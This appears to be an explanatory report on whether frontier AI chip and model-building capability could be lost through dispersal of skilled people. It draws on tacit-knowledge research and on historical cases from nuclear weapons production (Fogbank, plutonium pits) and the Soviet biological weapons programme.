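# Could frontier AI capability be lost if the people who build chips and models disperse?

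## What frontier AI capability depends on, and what it would mean to lose it

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. They run on advanced chips that very few companies can make, and very few teams know how to train them. Some of what the people in these companies and teams know is recorded in drawings, code and published papers. The rest is unwritten and passes from person to person at work. If these people stopped working together because rivals hired them away, a war scattered them, or a treaty shut down their employers, some of the ability to make frontier AI would presumably be lost. It is far less clear how much would be lost, or for how long. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in the 1990s that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this way, so that making them again would take partial reinvention and not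 just copying. Economists have measured losses of skill at aircraft plants and shipyards after production stopped.

A blockade of Taiwan or the collapse of a large AI laboratory would matter much more if the lost capability took fifteen years to recover than if it took one, so forecasters need to know how long recovery would take. The question matters more directly to people who propose a halt, meaning an internationally enforced agreement to stop developing more capable AI. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to replicate the AI chip supply chain, but it gives no calculation for that figure and calls its proposals first drafts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, argues that stopping the world's chip factories, packaging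 plants and memory makers is feasible because there are so few of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a country could join, build up a chip industry, withdraw, and go on making chips for years. A halt would be easier to maintain the less skill remains in place and the longer lost skill takes to return.

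### Three capabilities that could go

"Losing frontier AI" could mean losing any of three things, and they do not depend on the same people.

One capability is running the models that already exist. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run it. If Anyone Builds It notes that running a model takes much less hardware than training one. The staff needed are mostly server engineers, who are plentiful. The model's output wouldn't change if everyone who trained it retired. This capability ends when the chips wear out, unless someone can make new ones.

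Frontier AI capability also includes being able to build an equally good model again. That takes a training team, data and many chips, though the chips already in data centres would be enough. A country that lost every chip factory could still retrain while its existing hardware worked, but only if it still had people who knew how to manage the training.

Advancing the frontier takes all of this plus better chips or better algorithms, so it also takes people with a sense of which untried ideas deserve an expensive experiment. Dispersal threatens this capability most, because nobody can copy a chip or model that doesn't exist yet. The copies of model weights on hard drives all over the world support the claim that AI cannot be uninvented, but only for running models, not for the other two capabilities.

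### One chip and one model, from start to finish

Making an accelerator, the specialised chip that trains and runs AI models, starts in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. ASML builds the only commercial machines for EUV lithography there, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is* describes how the German company's laser produces this light by striking droplets of tin in a vacuum chamber. Each droplet turns into plasma and gives off a burst of light, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial machines, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Almost every material, including air, absorbs that light, so mirrors from the optics firm Zeiss, each with more than 100 layers, have to steer it to the wafer.

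ASML worked on the light source for about 25 years. The first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt, and chipmakers could not start volume production until the source reached 250 watts in 2018. The work requires skill in plasma physics and very precise engineering. That skill is spread across companies, since suppliers provide about 80% of ASML's bill of materials. ASML had 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

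ASML's work continues after delivery. It keeps engineers at its customers' plants around the clock, and each shift gives the next a written report on the previous twelve hours' problems. The engineers solve about 95% of issues locally and call on colleagues in other regions for the rest. ASML uses AI to diagnose faults but writes that EUV systems "still rely heavily on human expertise". Parts also wear out, so a machine that outlasted ASML would run for only a limited time. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that today's light sources run well over a year before someone must replace the mirror that collects the light.

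The machine goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns the fabs that make most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Nvidia, or another firm that owns no fab, supplies the design. Its engineers use specialised software and blocks of circuitry licensed from other companies. Much of the fab's skill goes into raising yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, by finding small causes of failure one at a time.

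To become an AI accelerator, a logic chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to join the two. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC also does most of the packaging, with a process called CoWoS. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that packaging is no longer a low-technology last step, because it determines bandwidth, heat and the usable yield of several expensive chips at once. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Losing some packaging or memory engineers that year would therefore have cut AI chip output sooner than losing the same number of the better-known people who make the logic chips.

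Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, equivalent to about nine equal firms. That last figure probably understates how concentrated the capability is, since it measures whose models people use, not who could train the best one.

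Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the finished accelerators into servers, which go into data centres. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the largest data centres held hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2025, and training one of the most powerful models occupied such chips for months. Keeping them all working on one calculation takes specialised skill. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, on a 2025 model that needed more computing power than any single cluster of machines could provide. The company had to train it across several clusters and could not use the software that had trained GPT-4 unchanged. Experience from one generation of models only partly carried over to the next.

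Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and the team must choose the data, architecture and settings, then keep the run going until it finishes. In post-training, the team trains the model further on selected examples, human judgements and problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training cost around $200 million and its post-training around $2 million. It also estimates that newer reasoning techniques, which are part of post-training, cut the pre-training needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. By that estimate, a team that kept its chips but lost those techniques would need about ten times the pre-training to reach the same performance.

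*If Anyone Builds It* guesses, based on the staff of the top companies, that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve AI algorithms, but acknowledges that other ways of counting give far more.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is recorded in words, drawings, numbers or code, so others can copy it without its author. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can, so people learn it through practice and personal contact. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), which takes the distinction from MacKenzie and Spinardi, gives an example from Iran. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, but many of the machines went out of balance and disintegrated because technicians had assembled them with bare hands. The trace of sweat left on the parts was enough to unbalance a rotor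 at 60,000 revolutions a minute. The engineers worked out for themselves that the technicians needed gloves, after losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

The classic study is of the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, interviewed their members, and traced the knowledge back to its North American sources. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reports that nobody he met had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged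 staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved people moving for a long period. Twice, scientists told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with Collins describes one thing the papers were missing. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and they copied the frame. The experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining must be very exact, but an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. More detailed papers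 do not seem to have solved the problem. In a later account that Commoncog quotes, Collins says that builders failed even with papers that listed manufacturers' part numbers.

The study is small, and Collins himself called the field untypical because it was so new that nobody had learned its craft as a student. Secrecy also makes its results harder to interpret, because the laboratories were competing. One scientist at the Canadian source admitted that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to do the work, so some of what the papers lacked could have been written down. Contact did not guarantee success, and one British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it fire, and gave up. The papers were a poor means of copying, but strong laboratories could build such lasers largely on their own. A British defence laboratory and a French one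 were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced design.

In Collins's second case, the skill took longer to spread. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck, and for about 20 years nobody in the West could match the result. A Glasgow group matched it in June 1999, after an exchange of visits. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) sorts the knowledge that passes through personal contact into five kinds. Its examples come from physics, but counterparts in chipmaking and model training are easy to imagine.

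- *Concealed knowledge.* The expert keeps the tricks of the trade back, or the journal has no room for them. An AI company's unpublished recipe for mixing its training data belongs here.
- *Mismatched salience.* Expert and learner attend to different things, so one does not think to tell and the other does not think to ask. The Russians hung their crystals on very short threads, and the Glasgow group had been using long ones. A training team that has always worked on one cluster might never mention a setting that causes trouble only on several.
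- *Ostensive knowledge.* Only pointing or showing conveys it. The thread needed a film of grease, and no vocabulary exists for exactly how much. The look of a training run that is about to go wrong may be similar.
- *Unrecognised knowledge.* The expert does something the right way without knowing that it matters, and the learner picks up the habit. A fab technician's unvarying order of cleaning steps could be like this.
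- *Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge.* People form acceptable sentences in their own language without knowing how, and they acquire the ability only by immersion. A researcher's feel for what counts as a plausible result in machine learning is a candidate.

The working-paper version, Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), finds that none of the last kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of science. If that holds elsewhere, engineers who scatter while their field is still active would lose little of it, but more would be lost over a gap of a whole generation. The paper adds that learners need to know that the thing can be done and how hard it is. The Glasgow physicists said that they had learned patience most of all. People rebuilding frontier AI after a dispersal would at least know that it had worked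 before.

Collins later regrouped all this into three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated because people are keeping secrets or have not noticed what others need to hear. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". He now places much of the laser builders' skill here, and an AI laboratory's unwritten list of settings that failed would also belong here. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot explain, such as balancing on a bike, an example from Chicago Reference. Fitting a delicate optical module by hand takes somatic knowledge, whereas model training involves hardly any. *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living in a group, and Collins sees no way, on present understanding, to write it down. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes gravitational-wave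 physicists who set aside a professional-looking paper at once, relying largely on judgement they had formed by talking within a closed circle. The AI counterpart would be a laboratory's shared sense of which of this month's papers deserve an expensive test.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, but a dispersal would affect them differently. Staff with some warning could write down much of the relational kind, while the collective kind may not survive without the group. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the collective category, arguing that Collins's evidence shows people interacting but nothing that belongs to the collective. If so, more of the skill might leave with each person and survive the break-up.

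### How people disperse, and what they leave behind

Poaching moves skilled people from one employer to another, often in groups, and hardly changes the world's total skill. Layoffs scatter people individually, many of them into other trades. Sanctions mostly leave a workforce in place but cut it off from foreign parts, tools and colleagues. War can destroy plants and kill experts within days. Closure under a treaty differs from the rest because it would shut every employer at once, leaving no rival to hire the staff, and because governments could decide in advance what to do with the files and machines. The table shows what each would probably leave behind, though real cases will differ.

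| | Records | Machines | Suppliers | Finished products | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | Stay with the old employer | Stay | Carry on | Stay in use | Regroup at a rival |
| Layoffs | Stay, with fewer readers | Stand idle or go to a buyer | Lose one customer | Stay in use | Scatter, often out of the field |
| Sanctions | Stay | Stay, but run short of parts | Stop deliveries | Stay in use, with few replacements | Mostly stay; foreigners leave |
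| War | May burn | May burn | Survive outside the war zone | Survive abroad | Die, flee or stay |
| Treaty closure | Depend on the treaty | Depend on the treaty | Lose customers everywhere | Depend on the treaty | Survive, but may not practise |

Records preserve know-how the longest. Carrigan notes that a 1960 report by the engineer Gernot Zippe helped Iraqi scientists with their centrifuges decades later. Machines preserve some of the skill that went into building them, but only while spare parts and service are available. Suppliers matter too, though they are easy to overlook. ASML gets four-fifths of its materials from outside, so if it lost its suppliers, it could keep all its employees and still be unable to build a machine.

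Finished products matter more in AI than in most industries because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. A surviving chip, like a surviving aircraft, can still be used, but only in one place at a time.

People are the hardest part of a capability to track. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet nuclear weapons scientists would sell their skills to Libya, North Korea or Pakistan, so they funded civilian work to keep the scientists at home. Carrigan reports that there was no mass exodus to such states, although many scientists emigrated to the West. States that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of the work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them back. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites, while the programmes meant to contain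 Soviet expertise focused on Russians leaving the country.

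## Nuclear weapons work in the United States after testing stopped

Unlike many of their Soviet counterparts, American nuclear weapons scientists kept their salaries and laboratories after the Cold War, but they lost the tests around which their work had been organised. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and has fielded no new warhead design since. Its designers kept working without tests. At about the time testing stopped, the country also closed several of the factories that made weapon parts, and some had to start again years later. The factories give a better idea of how long lost skill takes to return, but the argument about uninvention began with the designers.

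### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprints the argument he and Graham Spinardi published the year before, that some of the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons could be lost. Most people think the weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in every university library. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that this explicit knowledge will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but they argue that making the weapons also requires tacit knowledge, which dies out if one generation of practitioners has no successors. Because the records never contained the tacit knowledge, anyone who wants it back must develop it afresh, and they see no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time. They give the example of archaeologists who have taught themselves to chip flint tools, though nobody can be sure that their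 methods match those of Stone Age people. If states stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for a long time (MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest two generations), their successors would have diagrams and perhaps some old weapons, but would still have to do much of the inventing again.

All this depends on how much tacit knowledge the work needs. The first evidence MacKenzie and Spinardi offer is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The relevant physics was largely known by early 1943, and some of the physicists thought the rest would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, expected three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones to be enough for the theoretical problems. The first plan, in autumn 1942, had room for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site,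 but much of it came from engineering jobs that the physicists had assumed would be routine. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the knowledge the physicists lacked might have been explicit rather than tacit, and that somebody else could have looked it up for them in metallurgy and engineering sources.

The paper's second body of evidence is interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. By the late 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, written and corrected over decades. The designers insisted that the programs were approximations, and a prediction within 25% of the measured energy of an explosion counted as pretty good. They also relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which results to trust and which small changes matter. One designer had tried to write it all down in a classified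 textbook and had given up. A newcomer with the right physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another put the number at about seventy.

The production plants also depended on judgement. In the late 1980s they sent Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on some part mattered. The documents had never been exact enough to guarantee that another group could make the same thing. Batches of material vary, suppliers go out of business, new safety rules ban old substances, and new workers do things slightly differently. MacKenzie and Spinardi listed these problems about a decade before most of them occurred at one plant in Tennessee.

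Many of the designers opposed a test ban, and the need for judgement was an argument for testing, so they had a motive to emphasise it. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The last part of the argument is how the bomb spread to other countries. If a good description were enough to build a bomb, the states that had such a description should have built theirs much faster than the Americans did.

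| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy, no contact with the builders |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A little, from Soviet advisers who mostly kept quiet |

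The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb but ended up repeating most of the calculations and experiments. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. The British, who had worked at Los Alamos, wrote a manual from memory to avoid repeating the work. They planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons, and it had changed the design twice. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute part of the trouble to how the British had been spread around Los Alamos, where they saw a great deal but left some jobs that none of them had done.

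Livermore is an odder case because it was in the same country as Los Alamos. It opened in 1952 with the right to see all of Los Alamos's documents, but relations between the two staffs were bad. Its first two tests failed, and it had no success until March 1955. Lack of contact can't fully explain this, because Livermore had also chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Apart from Livermore, all these programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, which took most of the people and money, so the dates do not show how long the design work took. The Soviet Union was also much poorer than the United States and had just fought a war on its own territory. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes all seem to have succeeded with their first tests, which counts against the view that this skill is local and hard to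 acquire. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them took less time over that step than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention all these difficulties except the Soviet Union's relative poverty, and they refuse to estimate how many months or years tacit knowledge adds.

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore draw a modest conclusion. People starting again after a long pause would know that a bomb can be built and roughly how hard it is. They could borrow skills that the nuclear power industry and conventional arms makers had kept alive, and buy equipment that the pioneers had to build. They might also settle for a crude weapon. Iraq bought equipment on a large scale before 1991 and had money and scientists, but after some fifteen years it still had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled people and partly because Israel had bombed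 its reactor. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, in that it would slow a state that wanted to rearm, perhaps by enough for inspectors to notice in time. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they added that making disarmament permanent is ultimately a political problem.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, which Dennis published much later in the CIA's journal, reaches nearly the same view from the perspective of people who try to stop such programmes. A state without the tacit knowledge will probably succeed, but it will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer. Dennis also points out that the skill a task needs changes as the tools improve. When biologists first used PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy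 a machine and learn to use it. So although people forget skills during a pause, some of those skills may become unnecessary if neighbouring industries carry on.

### Designers who no longer tested

MacKenzie and Spinardi also worried about an accidental uninvention, in which a country keeps its weapons but loses the judgement behind them. A small precedent was the three years from 1958 when the United States stopped testing. Older staff remembered that people increasingly believed their computer programs then, especially after some of the senior designers had left. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons. If the recollections are right, three years was long enough for confidence to exceed competence. When 22 current and former Los Alamos leaders discussed the future in 1993, one feared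 that there would always be people willing to certify untested weapons, particularly their own.

The government responded with stockpile stewardship, a programme to keep the existing warheads reliable through calculation and laboratory experiment. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* recounts a difficult meeting with officials at which one laboratory director offered to find a way of doing without tests if the laboratories kept the resources they had received for testing. The budget began at $4.5 billion a year and has since passed $8 billion. It has paid for the world's most powerful laser, a machine that studies implosions, and very large computers. Any judgement about how well the skill has lasted has to start from the large sums spent on keeping it alive.

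Before testing stopped in 1992, a new weapons designer worked under a senior one, helped with other people's tests and competed for a test of their own. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied American weapons scientists since the 1980s, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the schedule. The designer said grown men had wept when theirs did not. When a test took place, everybody could see how good the prediction had been. People trained since 1992 have learned largely by recalculating old tests and comparing their answers with the archived measurements, which Gusterson called a pedagogy of diminishing returns. This can reveal errors in a young designer's calculation, but it can't show how well they would handle a question nobody has yet answered, which is what the older designers meant by judgement.

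Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, a US Air Force officer's study at the Air War College, argues that the skill was in danger after twenty years without testing. Buffett judged that neither the working environment nor the record-keeping system at Livermore did much to pass on tacit knowledge. Developing a new American weapon had taken six tests on average, and people had learned from each one. The study assesses the conditions for passing on skill but does not measure whether anyone had become worse at the job.

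It also offers a comparison from Germany, which had decided to close its nuclear power stations over about fifteen years. People did not want to train for a trade that was ending, so the number of students in nuclear science fell sharply. The regulator ran short of experts, even though it had to supervise the plants until the last one closed. Los Alamos had the same difficulty. A senior engineer there told the anthropologist Laura McNamara, who spent six years at the laboratory from 1997, that its mission was so uncertain that it was hard to promise recruits interesting work. The engineer doubted that younger colleagues could carry out a test, and asked how one saves a dying culture. Others joked to her that they were relics or dinosaurs.

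In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara found American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" nearly fifteen years after the last test. Although many of the most experienced designers had left, nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal. Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories planned to certify without a test. McNamara thinks MacKenzie and Spinardi focused too narrowly on technical skill. The weapons scientists were also a community with a shared identity and a purpose that the government still valued, and several thousand of them spent a decade developing new ways to tell whether a weapon would work.

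In a related reply in 2007, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued that designers' judgement was only one part of the knowledge behind the weapons. The rest was spread across many specialties, which people joined together using what he called transactional knowledge, roughly knowing how to work with specialists in neighbouring fields. Under stockpile stewardship, some specialties shrank, computing and laboratory experiments grew, and the skill changed form but did not vanish. The British experience in the table above fits his account rather well. More than twenty capable people returned to Britain from Los Alamos, but they still had gaps in areas where none of them had worked.

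If Sims is right, a capability is more likely to be lost when an organisation breaks up, even if all its members are still alive, than when a few leading experts retire. Breaking up a large AI laboratory would then do more damage than the number of famous researchers there suggests.

Both replies come from people employed at weapons laboratories, and both are better at explaining why the institutions survived than at showing that they can still do what they once did. McNamara's evidence is about confidence, which the designers of 1958 to 1961 also had. Congress was considering a new warhead in 2006, but it cut off the money in 2008 and President Obama cancelled the project the next year. A later warhead, the W93, is to rest on designs that the country had already tested. So nobody has yet asked the post-1992 generation to design a warhead that doesn't rest on tested designs, the hardest thing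 the older generation did, and then checked the result with an explosion.

The strong version of accidental uninvention has not come true in the 34 years since the United States stopped testing. The laboratories still exist and still certify the weapons, and their staff probably know more about how a weapon works, thanks to computer models, than their predecessors did. Whether judgement decays without tests is an open question, and will remain one while nobody tests. The period of two generations has not passed yet either. Someone who was fully trained and 35 years old in 1992 would be 69 now, so the handover from people with experience of testing to people without it is only now nearly complete. The United States also never had the kind of pause that the uninvention argument is about, because it kept paying thousands of people to think about nuclear weapons every day.

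A weapons laboratory can evidently keep its budget and most of its people and still do its work less well. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) summarises an article in which Gusterson reported the worst morale in Los Alamos's history and much damage to the laboratory's ability to look after the stockpile. He blamed government policy and bad management.

### Fogbank

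Production in the factories did pause. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The Department of Energy made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, stopped in the early 1990s, and dismantled the production line. In 2000 the department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), decided to resume production to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years.

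*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports that the makers had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or moved on. The remaining pilot plant had a few machines and could make small amounts for testing.

NNSA saw the danger from the start and planned to open a new production plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and others would look for a substitute that was easier to make. The plan was sensible, but NNSA carried out very little of it on time.

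The new plant started about a year late. GAO blames a construction schedule with no slack, a long disagreement between NNSA and its contractor about which safety rules applied, and the W76 programme manager's lack of authority over the building work. Nobody had built a new manufacturing facility at Y-12 for 30 years, so building one had also become an unfamiliar job. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify the staff and to calibrate the instruments. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed only after the agency found new funds in 2004. The staff then discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. The substitute was also late. NNSA finished its first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year behind schedule, after spending $69 million on the problems with Fogbank.

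Los Alamos, which had designed the warhead's nuclear components, published a technical account in its own journal in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes from it. Most of the original workers were no longer available, so the staff reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a plant that met modern health and safety standards. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead needed an impurity that the old process had always left in the material and that nobody had recorded as important. The staff revised the process to make the product as impure as before and had it certified in 2008.

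This is close to what Collins called unrecognised knowledge in his study of the sapphire crystals. If so, bringing the first makers of Fogbank back from retirement would probably not have solved the problem, because they could not have told anyone about something they had never noticed. More complete records of the intended process would probably not have solved it either, though they would have helped with other things. Keeping the old production line running would have solved it. Any competent modern chemist might have made the improvement that caused the problem.

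NNSA denies that it lost the recipe for Fogbank. In its answers to frequently asked questions, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints, the agency says that it had closed the factory and had to create a new one from scratch, and that retirements made this harder. The Center, an advocacy group, took GAO's audit as evidence of incompetent management and argued that poor planning had at least as much to do with the trouble as any lack of trained staff or modern buildings. The Arms Control Association read the audit in a similar way. The dispute was also political, because supporters of new warheads and factories, which both groups opposed, were using Fogbank as proof that American skill was wasting away.

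GAO does not say how much of the delay came from lost skill, but the dates allow a rough estimate. The plant started in about March 2006, and NNSA says that it has made Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning the process in the new plant therefore took about two years, on top of the earlier practice in the pilot plant. The planners had allowed two years for this, but the plant was about a year late, which roughly matches the one-year slip in the first warhead. So about two of the eight years between the decision and successful production went on recovering lost skill. The true figure may be lower, because even a plant with all its old staff would have needed time to get production running smoothly. The other six years went on planning, construction, safety rules and waiting for money.

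The $69 million equals about 3% of the roughly $2.1 billion that NNSA spent on extending the life of its warheads from 2003 to 2008.

The programme had run into a similar surprise before Fogbank. GAO had found extra costs of over $300 million and delays of about two years on the W87, the first warhead in the programme, partly because NNSA was restarting run-down factories and training technicians. In its own review of that episode, NNSA warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

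For another bomb, the B61, NNSA needed more of a plastic that it no longer made. It tried to develop a better one and failed. The military then dropped the requirement that had made the new material necessary, and NNSA recovered enough of the old plastic from bombs it was dismantling. The country had also decided to keep far fewer B61s, so NNSA needed less plastic. The programme could therefore continue without anyone relearning how to make the plastic, but this works only while there are old bombs to take apart.

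### Plutonium pits

Restarting pit production has taken far longer. A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead, and the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made more than a thousand a year at the height of the Cold War. Production there stopped in 1989, after federal agents raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes, and never resumed. The government eventually tore the buildings down.

Los Alamos took over making pits in the 1990s, on a much smaller scale. Its staff were in a better position than the Fogbank workers because they had never stopped handling plutonium and had made pits for experiments. Even so, the laboratory did not produce a pit fit for certification until 2003, and its first pits entered the stockpile in 2007. Production stopped again after about thirty pits for the W88 warhead. By 2012, an issue of the laboratory's plutonium research journal included a retrospective on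 the W88 work and how much had changed (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2012).

Stopping a second time did not help. In 2013 the laboratory suspended much of the work in its plutonium building, after many of its specialists in preventing accidental chain reactions had left. These specialists did not make pits, but nobody could safely make pits without them, as one would expect from Sims's account. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against pit production, lists press reports of further safety problems in 2018 and 2019.

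Congress has told NNSA to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030, but the agency has admitted that it will miss that date. It plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2024, NNSA announced the first finished pit for a new version of the W87. Los Alamos was originally due to reach 30 a year in 2026, but that target has slipped towards the end of the decade. Production at Savannah River will not begin until the 2030s.

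The first pit of the new series came 35 years after Rocky Flats closed, but recovering the skill took only part of that time. For much of the period the United States put little effort into making pits. It was reducing its arsenal and had thousands of old pits in storage, so it had little reason to pay for new ones. Lost skill mattered most between the mid-1990s and 2007, when Los Alamos was learning to make pits to a production standard and to certify them without a nuclear test. Some of those eleven or so years also went to installing equipment and meeting modern safety rules. Since then the main obstacles have been buildings, regulation, changes of plan and a shortage of trained people, which the stops and starts made worse.

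The Manhattan Project, by contrast, produced its first pits about three years after it began, with nobody to learn from. It had nearly unlimited money and accepted risks to its workers that no American regulator would allow today. A government in a similar hurry could presumably restore pit production much faster than the United States has.

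## The Soviet biological weapons programme, its moves and its break-up

The American nuclear laboratories kept most of their people in the same places, working for the same employer, but the Soviet biological weapons programme moved work to new sites and broke up after 1991. It had employed thousands of people across the country, many of them in Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme was illegal for its last two decades, because the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes that outsiders learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected to the West in 1989 and 1992.

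Much of what outsiders know about the daily work comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who with a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, technicians and managers. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that such weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that results rarely match the money spent. She puts Soviet spending at about $35 billion over sixty years and American spending at about $700 million over 27. By the 1960s the two programmes had achieved about the same, although the Soviet one had started twenty years earlier. The Soviet programme expanded enormously after 1972 but never produced the new generation of weapons that had become its main goal. She thinks this is because materials, equipment and publications are fairly easy to get, but the skill to use them is not.

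### Moving the work to a new site

In 1979 an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, killed dozens of people. The programme had not yet finished developing the product. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a symposium on her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that the programme completed the production process only in the early 1980s, at a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Large-scale testing did not begin until the late 1980s.

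After the accident, it took a few years or most of a decade to get a working result, depending on what counts as working. The dates don't show how much of that time went on relearning, because Stepnogorsk also had to finish a job that Sverdlovsk had never finished. Philip Egert, who reviewed the book for the symposium, notes that both the Soviet Union and the United States had long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when they moved such work between sites.

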